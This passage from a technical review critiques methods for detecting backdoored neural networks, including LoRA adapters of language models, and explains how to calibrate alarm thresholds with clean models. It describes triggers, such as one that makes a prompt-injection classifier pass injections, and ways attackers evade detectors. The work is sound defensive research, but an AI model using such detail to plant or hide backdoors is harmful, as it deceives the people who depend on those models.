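Jiang and colleagues trained OCGEC on 2,048 clean shadow models per task. They varied the learning rate, number of epochs and weight initialization across these models, which made them more diverse than MNTD's clean models. They report AUCs from 85.94% to 100%.

| Task | Pasted | Blended | Random settings | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 97.27% | 88.19% | 99.09% | 99.61% |
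| Colour pictures | 93.36% | 85.94% | 98.42% | 100% |
| Spoken commands | 94.53% | 91.41% | 98.23% | 96.50% |
| Film reviews | 93.75% | not tested | 92.97% | 100% |

OCGEC had the best score in 11 of these 15 tests, and three of the four exceptions were on blended triggers. Its scores average 95.3%, and only six of the 15 fit the abstract's figure of "more than 98%". The WaNet result of 100% on film reviews is also hard to understand, because WaNet works by warping images and the description of the experiments mentions only the pasted attack for film reviews.

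Many of the reported AUCs look like plain accuracies. With 128 clean and 128 backdoored models there are 16,384 pairs, so an AUC can take thousands of different values. But 8 of the 13 figures below 100% match a multiple of 1/256 to two decimal places (93.36% is 239/256, for example), and only about one in 39 would do so by chance. An AUC has this form when a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and on a balanced test it then equals accuracy. The scores for one-class MNTD in the same comparison also follow this pattern. If this reading is right, 93.36% means 17 mistakes among 256 models, and the FPR could be anywhere from zero, if all 17 are missed backdoors, to 13%, if all are false alarms.

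Jiang and colleagues report neither rate, so nobody can calculate OCGEC's precision at a realistic prevalence. They also did not test OCGEC on a set of mostly clean models, although class imbalance partly motivated their work.

The detector was tested on six larger architectures using colour pictures, with 200 clean training models and 25 test models of each kind. The AUC ranged from 86.56% to 94.88%, and from 75.43% to 96.54% against attackers who knew the detector and trained their models to evade it.

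### How much depends on the features

The most useful experiment in the paper keeps the one-class step and replaces the features. It covers the pasted attack on three tasks.

| Features | Colour pictures | Spoken commands | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 50% or less | 50% or less | 50% or less |
| Variational graph auto-encoder | 60.67% | 57.44% | 72.21% |
| DeepWalk | 73.82% | 69.65% | 75.37% |
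| GraphMAE | 84.36% | 90.16% | 87.92% |
| OCGEC's own encoder | 93.36% | 94.53% | 93.75% |

PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions in which the clean models vary most. Here it does no better than guessing, probably because networks with random starting weights have their neurons in arbitrary order, so most of the variation between clean models is just reordering. Huster and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting each block of weights. GraphMAE, the masked auto-encoder that OCGEC adapts, already achieves most of the gain.

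The DeepWalk row is odd because DeepWalk should have scored about 50%. In its standard form, it learns from random walks along a graph's edges and doesn't use the numbers stored at the nodes, and networks with the same architecture have identical edges. Either Jiang and colleagues adapted it to use the weights, or their clean and backdoored networks differed in some way unrelated to backdoors.

All five feature sets in the table come from clean models alone, but a defender who has only clean models cannot tell which sets work and which fail. Jiang and colleagues could rank them only because they had backdoored models to test on.

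### The training data behind OCGEC's test models

A more serious doubt is that OCGEC may have scored well just by separating lightly trained networks from well-trained ones. The clean models used to train the detector were themselves trained on 2% of each dataset, while the backdoored test models were trained on 50%. That would be possible if the clean test models were also trained on 2%.

| Task | Accuracy of clean models, 2% of data | Clean models, 50% | Backdoored models (pasted), 50% |
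|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 44.6% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Colour pictures | 42.3% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Spoken commands | 68.3% | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| Film reviews | 70.6% | 74.4% | 74.5% |

It is unclear from the paper which clean models were in the test. For the six larger architectures, Jiang and colleagues report training clean models on 10% of the data and backdoored ones on 50%. They give no separate figure for the clean test models, which suggests that clean models had less data in the test too. But they also list the accuracy of clean models trained on 50%, and they borrow much of their setup from Xu and colleagues, whose clean target models were as accurate as the backdoored ones.

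The rival methods' scores favour the second reading. One-class MNTD uses a model's answers, so it should easily have separated road-sign networks with 45% accuracy from those with 97%, but its best score on road signs was 76%. OCGEC's scores are easier to explain on the first reading, at least if its yes-or-no verdicts came from the sphere. On the second reading, clean networks with 97% accuracy must then have landed inside a region learned from networks with 45%, while equally accurate backdoored networks landed outside.

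It is therefore still unknown how much of OCGEC's success has to do with backdoors. Rerunning the experiment with clean and backdoored test models trained on the same amount of data would resolve this.

### BARBIE's competition between classes

BARBIE, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, measures how strongly the internal representation of one class overrides that of another. The defender cuts the network at a middle layer. The part before the cut turns an input into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and the part after the cut, f_c, turns that list into a label. Take a representation v_b that leads to label b and another, v_k, that leads to label k. The relative competition score from b to k is the smallest share β of v_k in a blend of the two that changes the label to k:

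f_c((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = k

Suppose b leads k by 3 points at v_b, k leads b by 1 point at v_k, and the lead changes linearly between them. At share β, b's lead is 3(1 − β) − β, which reaches zero at β = 0.75. The score is therefore 0.75 from b to k and 0.25 from k to b.

A trigger has to override whatever else an image contains, so it should disturb these scores. In a preliminary test on colour images, Zhang and colleagues found averages of 0.52 and 0.44 for two classes of a clean network. For the affected class in four backdoored networks, the averages were 0.65, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.35. Only the first attack, a fixed patch that works on any image, raised the score, so a detector that flagged only unusually dominant classes would have missed the other three.

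That test used real images, including some with triggers, which a defender wouldn't have. BARBIE instead constructs two representations of each class using gradient descent through the network. The ordinary one makes the network as confident in that class as possible. The isolated one also lowers the network's confidence in all other classes, with strength α, which should leave more of the trigger's influence in the target class. The detector then computes competition scores between the isolated and ordinary representations. This takes a third of a second for a digit classifier and 93 seconds for a road-sign classifier, whose 43 classes produce 1,806 scores.

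### Normal ranges from 60 clean models

BARBIE turns the scores into a set of indicators: each score, the averages for each class in both directions, the differences between those averages, and seven summary statistics such as the standard deviation. This gives 127 indicators for a ten-class network. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues made 200 clean models and used 60 of them to find the lowest and highest normal value of every indicator.

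Such ranges are too narrow on their own. A new clean model has a 2 in 61 chance, about 3%, of falling outside the range of 60 others on any one indicator, and it has 127 opportunities to do so. Without an adjustment, the FPR was between 16% and 22%. BARBIE therefore widens the ranges, most of all for the indicators that vary most among clean models. (The printed formula multiplies the upper limit by a weight that is often below 1, which would narrow the range. The intended multiplier is presumably larger.)

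With the widened ranges, the false positive rate was 2.29% on handwritten digits, 3.65% on CIFAR-10, 3.57% on ImageNette (ten classes of larger photographs) and 0.29% on road signs. The true positive rate varies with the attack, but the false positive rate doesn't, because the ranges come only from clean models.

| Kind of attack | Tests | Lowest TPR | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger works on images of any class | 24 | 91.43% | 98.9% |
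| Trigger works on one source class only | 16 | 83.95% | 95.9% |
| Trigger differs from image to image | 8 | 99.89% | 99.99% |
| Clean-label (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 8 | 96.81% | 99.6% |

These results are strong, and the comparison was fairly demanding because six of the seven rival methods set their thresholds using both clean and backdoored models, an advantage BARBIE lacked. The seventh was MNTD, whose figures in this test are suspect for the reasons given earlier.

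The FPRs are reported to two decimal places, but only about 140 clean models per dataset remained for testing, which is too few for that precision. Even zero false alarms among 140 models is compatible with a true FPR of 2%. Those models also had the same architecture and training data as the 60 used to set the ranges, so the test doesn't cover clean models from other suppliers.

### Backdoored models in BARBIE's settings

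BARBIE's ranges come from clean models, but its settings differ between datasets. The parameter that widens the ranges, for example, is 1 for digits, 0.75 for CIFAR-10, 0.35 for ImageNette and 0.45 for road signs. Zhang and colleagues explain that too little widening causes false alarms and too much causes misses. A defender could use clean models to limit false alarms but would need backdoored models to detect misses, so clean models alone can't reveal the best values.

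The strength α matters even more on two of the datasets. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the average TPR from 64% to 99% on digits and from 41% to 97% on CIFAR-10. For vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0. They don't describe how they chose these values. If they chose them using the backdoored test models, the published TPRs are somewhat too high, and a defender facing a new kind of network would have to guess α.

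BARBIE also performed worse in settings further from its original one. On two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, its FPR rose to 5.28% and 5.47%, while its TPR stayed at or above 89.74%. On the same datasets, ABS, an older method that stimulates individual neurons, did better against a simple patch trigger, with a TPR above 99% and an FPR below 0.5%. In networks built on a self-supervised encoder, one attack reduced BARBIE's TPR to 74.44% at an FPR of 5.93%.

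Reference models assumed to be clean can be compromised, for instance if they come from a public repository. Zhang and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of the reference models with backdoored ones and used a standard outlier filter to remove suspicious values before setting the ranges. Most results barely changed. In one of the worst cases, an image-filter trigger on ImageNette that worked on a single source class, 5% contamination lowered the TPR from 84.55% to 77.05% and raised the FPR from 3.57% to 6.76%.

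BARBIE also caught at least 99.69% of backdoored models when attackers tried to make the representations of triggered images either resemble normal ones or spread out. But neither attack directly trained a model to have normal competition scores, which an attacker who had studied BARBIE would probably try first.

### LoRA adapters, where the base model is known

Fine-tuned language models are easier to compare than networks trained from scratch, because a defender who knows the base model can subtract its weights. A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W that it changes, and the model uses W + BA. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it contains 9 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 contain only 96,000 in total. Suppliers usually share the adapter as a separate file, so the defender can examine BA directly without subtracting the base weights.

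Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each adapter with 20 numbers by computing five statistics on the update to each of four attention matrices in one late layer. Several of these statistics come from the singular values, which measure how strongly an update acts along each of its independent directions. They reason that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate the update in a few directions. An update with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 is more concentrated than one with 4, 3 and 3, because its largest value accounts for 80% of the total rather than 40%.

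A logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified all 100 test adapters (50 clean and 50 backdoored) for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fit the classifier and its threshold on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per base model, so this is a binary detector rather than a one-class one. They set the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score. Because 20% of those 500 adapters were backdoored, the classifier's raw probabilities reflect a prevalence of 20%, and correcting them for the rarity of backdoors has to start from 20% rather than 50%.

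The test was also easy. The backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the calibration set, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The paper describes the backdoored adapters' triggers and poisoning rates but not their ordinary training data, so the classifier might partly have detected a difference in subject matter. With 50 clean adapters per base model, the true FPR could be almost 6% even after a perfect score.

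### Four clean adapters

The other perfect result is based on even fewer clean examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a language model's input. The backdoor made the model call an injection harmless whenever the text began with a reference to a particular internet standard. Lelle measured the size of the update to each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, adjusted each size for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the results. This standard deviation was higher for all 30 backdoored adapters than for any of the four clean ones.

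Lelle picked this statistic from 19 candidates by their AUC on the same 34 adapters. That alone doesn't explain the result, because a statistic unrelated to backdoors would put the four clean adapters in the four lowest or four highest places among the 34 only about once in 23,000 tries. The threshold is less reliable. It is set at the highest of the four clean values, and a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. The usual imbalance is reversed here, with 88% of the adapters backdoored, so there are few of the clean models that are most needed to set a threshold.

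The statistic also failed to carry over to other base models.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC of the chosen statistic | Best AUC of any statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | at most 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 adapters in total | | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In the larger Qwen model, the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence because it comes from only six adapters. Even if three were clean and three backdoored, a useless statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from. The threshold set at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. The defender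 can fix this by calibrating each rank separately, since the adapter's configuration file gives the rank.

The two studies disagree about what a backdoor does to an adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the update's concentration in a few directions helped reveal a backdoor, while its overall size was their weakest indicator. Lelle found the reverse: size was by far the best indicator, and most measures of concentration performed near chance. Both could be right, because the tasks, triggers and layers all differed. But a defender with only clean adapters would have no basis for choosing between size and concentration.

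Running the model may be the safer option. Lelle also tried a behavioural detector, which adds 21 phrases to the start of test prompts and checks whether any of them change the answers. The threshold set on the small Qwen model worked on the larger one and on Llama without retuning. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector caught fewer backdoored adapters, 83% to 87%, with no false alarms. Bulut found a similar advantage to running the model with fully fine-tuned models. The language model that reviews weight summaries did not demonstrably outperform a short rule-based script, and it caught more backdoors when its evidence came from a test of the running model that took little compute.

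Some weight-based methods work without backdoored examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes point to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But a clean model also has a top-ranked token, so the ranking alone does not show whether a model is backdoored. The ranking also failed when attackers penalised the pattern it relies on during training. In all eight such models, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network, but no longer overall.

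### MIST, a model of normal updates

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) also examines how a model changes, but in image classifiers, and comes closer to true one-class detection. Its detector, MIST, learns how a clean update shifts a network's internal activity and flags any update that shifts it differently.

The defender splits the original clean training set in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. Repeating this with 15 different splits gives 15 pairs of networks, before and after a clean update. MIST feeds both networks in a pair the same clean test images and records the values in the last convolutional layer. For each predicted class, it summarises those values as a histogram, or spectrum, and measures the distance between the spectra before and after the update. Each clean update to a ten-class network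 is therefore represented by ten distances.

With the average μ and covariance Σ of these lists, MIST scores a new update x by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², measures how unusual the distances are, accounting for some classes varying more than others and several tending to vary together. If the distances follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. Pasini and colleagues set the threshold at its 99.9% point, which is 29.6 for ten classes, so in theory the detector flags one clean update in 1,000.

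Fifteen pairs are too few for that theory to hold. If Σ were estimated directly from 15 lists of ten distances, D² would exceed 29.6 for more than half of all clean updates. With the 43 road-sign classes, the data would not determine Σ. Pasini and colleagues use a standard correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler shape. This correction makes the score usable, but the real FPR could still be well above 0.1%.

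They tested MIST on ten clean updates per dataset and ten backdoored ones for each of eight attacks. They then added a second clean update to every network without changing the reference. (In the results for the second update, the column headings appear to be in the wrong order. The counts below follow the order that fits the stated accuracies.)

| Dataset | Backdoored flagged, one update | Clean flagged, one update | Backdoored flagged, after a second clean update | Clean flagged, after a second clean update |
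|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Road signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

After one update, MIST detected 89% of the backdoored networks and raised no false alarms on 40 clean ones, though its actual false positive rate could be as high as 7%. MIST was 95% accurate, compared with 75% for the best of three rival methods, but the rivals did not have a trusted earlier version to compare with.

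Pasini and colleagues set MIST's threshold without using any backdoored networks. Such networks may have influenced the choice of layer, since the researchers tried adding other layers and dropped them when detection got worse, but earlier research had already given them reason to prefer a late layer. The method's main drawback is that the defender needs the trusted earlier version, its full training set and enough computing power for 15 rounds of training and fine-tuning.

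The second update raised the false alarms from none to 6 of 40, although all 40 networks were trained only on clean data. Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the reference when new trusted data becomes available. A team that updates its model every month would have to repeat the 15 runs regularly or accept more and more false alarms on its own updates.

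## Setting the alarm threshold from clean models

The FPR depends only on how clean models score, so a defender can choose it using clean models alone. This works for both balanced and one-class detectors, even if the detector was trained on backdoored shadow models. After training, the defender runs the detector on a separate group of clean calibration models and sets the threshold near the top of their scores. If a high score means "normal", as in an OCSVM, the defender reverses the sign first.

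The threshold has to be calibrated on clean models that weren't used to train the detector. Training fits the detector to its own shadow models, so other clean models tend to get more suspicious scores than the clean models in the training set. For the same reason, the one-class SVM's ν doesn't reliably predict the false positive rate.

### The highest score, a quantile or a p-value

The simplest rule flags any model that scores above every calibration model. If a new clean model comes from the same source as the n calibration models, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The new model therefore raises a false alarm with probability 1/(n + 1), or 1.6% with 60 calibration models.

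A single odd calibration model can push that threshold very high. A quantile is steadier. With 199 calibration models, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score gives an average FPR of 10/200, or 5%, and one extreme score hardly moves the threshold.

The conformal p-value turns the same ranking into a number for each target model. If c calibration models score at least as high as the target, then

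p = (1 + c) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. If three of 199 calibration models score as high as the target, p is 4/200, or 2%. The defender flags every model whose p-value is at most a chosen level α, and so flags a clean model with probability at most α, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Researchers can also use such thresholds to compare detectors fairly. *IDEA* (2026), which concerns input-level detection, uses conformal thresholds with the same limit on FPR for every method in its experiments.

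A p-value of 1% does not mean that the model has a 1% chance of being clean. If a detector has a TPR of 95% at that threshold and 0.1% of models are backdoored, only about 9% of the models it flags are backdoored.

With n calibration models, no p-value can fall below 1/(n + 1), so a defender who wants a significance level of 0.1% needs at least 999 of them. The last column below assumes 12 seconds per model, the training time for Xu and colleagues' digit classifiers.

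| Calibration models | Smallest possible p-value | FPR of the highest-score rule, 95% upper limit | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 14.6% | 4 minutes |
| 60 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 12 minutes |
| 199 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 40 minutes |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.3 hours |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 33 hours |

The two middle columns differ because 1/(n + 1) is the average FPR over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. With 60 models, one defender in 20 will draw a set that happens to score low and get an FPR above 4.9%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that the average may satisfy someone with many independent applications, while someone committed to a single calibration set may want a stronger guarantee. To be 95% sure of an FPR below 0.1%, a defender needs about 3,000 models.

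Ranking a new score against those of 15 clean updates can't give a p-value below 6%. Going lower requires assuming a shape for the distribution of clean scores, as MIST did when it used 15 clean updates to set its threshold at a theoretical 0.1%.

### A conformal test for whole models

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) detects backdoors using a conformal p-value. To score a model, it takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise, and records how often the model gives each label. It averages these frequencies over the images and uses the largest average as the score. In a clean model with four classes, moderate noise rarely changes a label, so each label's average frequency, and therefore the score, is close to 0.25. A small, robust trigger raises the score because the model labels some of the noisy copies of every image as the attacker's target class.

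Xiang and colleagues calibrated the threshold with 100 clean shadow models per dataset, each trained on a few thousand images. Such poorly trained models often score higher than well-trained clean ones, which sets the threshold too high. This keeps the FPR low but makes the detector miss backdoors, so they tried discarding the highest calibration scores. With none discarded and α at 5%, the detector raised no false alarms on three datasets and had an average TPR of 77%. With the top 20 discarded, the TPR rose to 89%, but the detector flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

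The theorem in the same paper allows for this. If clean targets scored like the shadow models, discarding 20 of 100 calibration scores would give an expected FPR of 25/101, or about 25%. On road signs and house numbers the FPR stayed at zero, presumably because the shadow models scored well above the clean targets. So the "5%" in such a test is a setting, and a user who discards calibration scores has to work out the actual FPR separately.

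CBD's formula also leaves out the 1 in the numerator, so a model that scores above all the remaining calibration models gets a p-value of zero. This lets the detector raise alarms at the 5% level with only ten shadow models, whereas the smallest p-value the standard formula can give with ten is 9%. After discarding the top two of the ten, the detector flags any model that scores above the other eight. A clean target that resembled the shadow models would be flagged 3 times in 11. Xiang and colleagues report that ten shadow models work about as well as 100, and the FPR on CIFAR-10 was again 25%.

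### Screening many models at once

Even an FPR of 0.1% produces ten false alarms among 10,000 clean models. That is acceptable if there are also 100 true alarms, but not if there is only one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly limits the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false (a batch with no alarms counts as zero).

The defender picks a target rate q and sorts the p-values of the m models from smallest to largest. The defender then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / m, and flags the first k models.

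Suppose a defender screens 20 models against 199 calibration models with q = 10%. The limit for the k-th model is k × 0.5%.

| Position k | Calibration models scoring as high | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5% | 1.0% | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | yes |
| 5 | 8 | 4.5% | 2.5% | no |
| 6 | 21 | 11.0% | 3.0% | no |

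The other 14 p-values are above 11%, and the limits never exceed 10%, so the largest k is 4. The defender flags four models, including the second, even though its p-value is above its own limit. A plain 5% threshold would have flagged the fifth as well.

The guarantee is that, over many such batches, false alarms make up at most 10% of the flagged models on average, though the share can be higher in a particular batch. The defender doesn't have to know the prevalence of backdoored models in advance. If a batch contains none, every alarm is false, so the guarantee means at most one such batch in ten produces any alarm. With a plain 5% threshold, nearly two thirds of clean batches of 20 would produce at least one.

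The original proof assumes independent p-values, but these are dependent because every target is ranked against the same calibration models. If those models happen to score low, all the targets look suspicious. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence, in which p-values tend to rise and fall together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives the same result. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) adds the other condition, that each p-value must be valid on its own, which is met when the calibration scores come from held-out data.

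Detecting rare backdoors requires a very large calibration set. Suppose ten of 10,000 target models are backdoored, q is 10%, and all ten score above every calibration model. With 9,999 calibration models, about one clean target will too. All 11 then have a p-value of 0.01%, which is below the limit of 0.011% at k = 11, so the defender flags them all. With only 999 calibration models, about ten clean targets tie with the ten backdoored ones at a p-value of 0.1%. This is above the limit of 0.02% at k = 20, so the defender flags none of them, even though the backdoored models have the lowest possible p-value.

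An empty list of flagged models is then no evidence that the models are clean. A defender who doesn't have 10,000 calibration models would do better to inspect the highest-scoring models by hand.

### Clean models trained another way

All of these rules assume that a clean target model comes from the same distribution as the calibration models. A supplier who used a different learning rate, architecture or amount of data can break that assumption without planting a backdoor.

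In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar also tested the paper's token-ranking statistic as a detector, setting the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. Every backdoored model exceeded it, scoring 1.34 to 12.3 times the threshold. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate also exceeded it, scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

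The likely cause is that the method subtracts a clean reference model's weight changes from the suspect's. A model trained at a quarter of the rate has changed much less, so the difference consists mostly of the reference's changes and looks unlike the difference between two ordinary models. Khilar rescaled each model's changes to the typical clean size before subtracting. False alarms fell from two of six clean models to none, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, however, the true FPR could still be 39%.

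A threshold 10% higher would also have removed both false alarms without missing any additional backdoored models. But no model in the original calibration set had been trained at the lower rate, so Khilar couldn't have known to raise the threshold.

Yu and colleagues report a much larger failure, in which BARBIE's normal ranges flagged 59% of their 210 clean models, compared with under 4% on BARBIE's four main datasets. They suggest that the variety of their clean models caused this, but the number of reference models may matter as much. They had 160 clean models for setting up the detectors, or about nine for each of 18 combinations of architecture and dataset. If BARBIE's ranges came from nine models instead of 60, they would have been far too narrow even for models trained in exactly the same way.

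Changing the training recipe doesn't always affect clean models' scores, and a defender can test whether it does. Xiang and colleagues tested whether imbalanced training data would trigger their detector by training 20 clean models on equal classes and 20 with one class more than doubled. The average scores were 0.445 and 0.429 respectively, a difference well within the ordinary variation.

### Using the other classes as the baseline

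*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) compares the classes within the suspect model, so it needs no calibration models. For each class, it searches for the input that maximizes the margin between that class's score and the highest score of any other class. A backdoor tends to inflate the margin of its target class, because the model overfits to a pattern that appears in many training images.

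The detector fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to all the margins except the largest. With K classes and a largest margin r, the p-value is

p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1)

where H(r) is the share of the fitted curve below r. In a ten-class model, a margin above 99% of the curve gives a p-value of 8.6%, and one above 99.9% gives 0.9%.

Counting alone could never produce a p-value of 0.9% from nine margins, so values that small come from the tail of the fitted curve, where there are no data. Leaving out the largest margin also makes the curve too narrow for a clean model, which probably adds to the false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a nominal level of 5% gave an actual FPR of 11.3%, and a nominal 1% gave 6.7%. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to networks whose neurons communicate in pulses.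 At a nominal 5%, the adapted test flagged 5 of 30 clean models.

Wang and colleagues also built a clean model to cause a false alarm in their own test. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a wide margin for the "truck" class, without using any trigger or wrong label. The model was 91.4% accurate, and its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. One of their backdoored models had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, more than 20,000 times larger, so no threshold could have flagged the backdoored model and passed the clean one.

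This case was artificial, and Wang and colleagues point out that an honest developer would have no reason to train this way. In their other, more ordinary example, a clean model trained on far more images of one class than of the others can also fail the test. The usual remedy is to sample the classes evenly during training, but the supplier has to do this, and the defender may not know whether they did. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean reference models, though they acknowledge that having them would make the problem easier by allowing a conformal threshold.

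### Are natural Trojans false alarms?

Natural Trojans, which are trigger-like patterns in models that nobody attacked, make false alarms harder to count. Wang and colleagues call them intrinsic backdoors and consider distinguishing them from planted ones an open problem. They suspect that these patterns explain why their test flagged two of ten clean models trained on three-dimensional point clouds. Li and colleagues give the extreme example of a model designed to detect a certain pattern in images. Such a model is working correctly even though it responds to the pattern exactly as a backdoored model would.

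Whether an alarm on such a model is an error depends on what the defender is deciding. It is a false alarm, and possibly a damaging one, if the defender is deciding whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage. But if the decision is whether to put the model in a vehicle, the alarm is correct when an attacker can exploit the pattern. Reese and colleagues write that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

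The defender has to decide whether to keep models with natural Trojans in the calibration set, because the choice changes the threshold. Suppose that 4 of 200 calibration models have natural Trojans and score above all the rest. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score, so the detector misses a backdoored model that scores above every ordinary model but below that threshold. If the defender removes the four, the threshold drops to the highest ordinary score. The detector then flags about 2.5% of models without planted backdoors, but four fifths of those flagged models have a real weakness.

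The lower threshold seems better for most buyers, provided that someone examines each flagged model before anyone blames the supplier. The defender should then report the two kinds of alarm separately, because combining them would make the detector look either less accurate or better at finding attacks than it is.

### Thresholds tuned on backdoored models

Yu and colleagues instead chose the threshold for DFBScanner, their final-layer detector, and which of 62 measurements it would use, by maximising F1 on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. Backdoored models made up 84% of this set, whereas a defender would expect mostly clean models in use.

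The threshold with the best F1 depends on the share of backdoored models, as the ten scored models showed. When 84% of the models are backdoored, false alarms barely lower F1. Even a detector that flagged all 1,024 models would have an F1 of 0.92.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose an idealised detector's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for clean models and on 3 for backdoored ones. This detector has an AUC of 98%.

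| Backdoored share of the tuning set | Threshold with the best F1 | TPR | FPR | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.92 | 98% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.46 | 94% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.11 | 81% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 2.77 | 59% | 0.28% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 3.35 | 36% | 0.04% | 47% |

The FPR falls by a factor of more than 400 from the first row to the last. If a defender instead used clean models to set the FPR at 0.1%, the threshold would be 3.09, the TPR 46% and the precision 32%, regardless of how many backdoored models were available for tuning.

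DFBScanner separates the two kinds of model better than this, so its threshold caused fewer errors. Even so, the FPR of 0.95% in the paper's abstract is optimistic. It comes from 2 false alarms among 210 clean models, which Yu and colleagues drew mostly at random from a collection of 382. On the full collection, the detector raised 16 false alarms, an FPR of 4.2%, so 14 of them must have come from the 172 models outside the smaller test. A random draw would rarely split the false alarms so unevenly, and the paper doesn't explain the imbalance. If 0.1% of models are backdoored, the higher FPR reduces the precision from about 9% to 2%.

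Yu and colleagues repeated the tuning with three other mixtures of attacks and targets and got 10 to 12 false alarms on the same 382 clean models. The number of false alarms didn't simply follow the number of backdoored models, and none of the mixtures came close to a realistic ratio of clean to backdoored models.

Another of their tests gave a better result without a tuned threshold. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they mixed one backdoored model into the 11 to 25 clean ones and flagged models whose scores were unlike those of the rest of the batch. This caught all 18 backdoored models, with one false alarm among the 382 clean ones. With three backdoored models per combination, it caught 51 of 54 with no false alarms. The method needs a batch of mostly clean models that share an architecture and a task. Where one exists, the batch can replace the labelled tuning set.

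### Calibrating across training recipes

Before relying on a threshold, a defender can look for the kind of failure that Khilar found. The calibration models should come from several training recipes that real suppliers might use, because even a thousand models from one recipe show only how models vary within that recipe. The recipes should differ in learning rate, amount of data, training length and starting weights.

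Suppose the defender trains 100 clean models with each of 11 recipes. The defender leaves out one recipe at a time, sets the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on the other ten, and counts the alarms among the 100 models left out. About one alarm is normal, and five or more would happen by chance only about once in 300 tries. The defender has to keep the results for each recipe separate, because the overall rate can hide one bad recipe. If ten recipes give one alarm each and the low-learning-rate recipe gives 30, the overall FPR is 3.6%, which looks tolerable, but a supplier who uses that recipe will have about 30% of its clean models rejected.

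If a recipe fails the check, the best fix is to rescale the score, as Khilar did, if it works, because this removes the difference without raising the threshold for every model. If the file reveals the recipe, as it does for LoRA rank, the defender can calibrate each recipe separately. Otherwise the defender has to set the threshold to suit the worst recipe, and the detector will miss more backdoors. After any of these changes, the defender should repeat the check on recipes that weren't used to choose the change.

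With 100 models per recipe, this check finds only large failures. Zero alarms among 100 models is still compatible with an FPR of 3%, and confirming an FPR of 0.1% would take about 3,000 models per recipe. The check also covers only 11 recipes. Even if suppliers choose recipes the same way the defender does, a new recipe has a 1 in 12 chance of being worse than all 11. Once the large failures are gone, a defender with time to train another 1,000 models would usually learn more from 50 new recipes with 20 models each than from training more models with the old ones.

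## Comparing the two kinds of detector at realistic ratios

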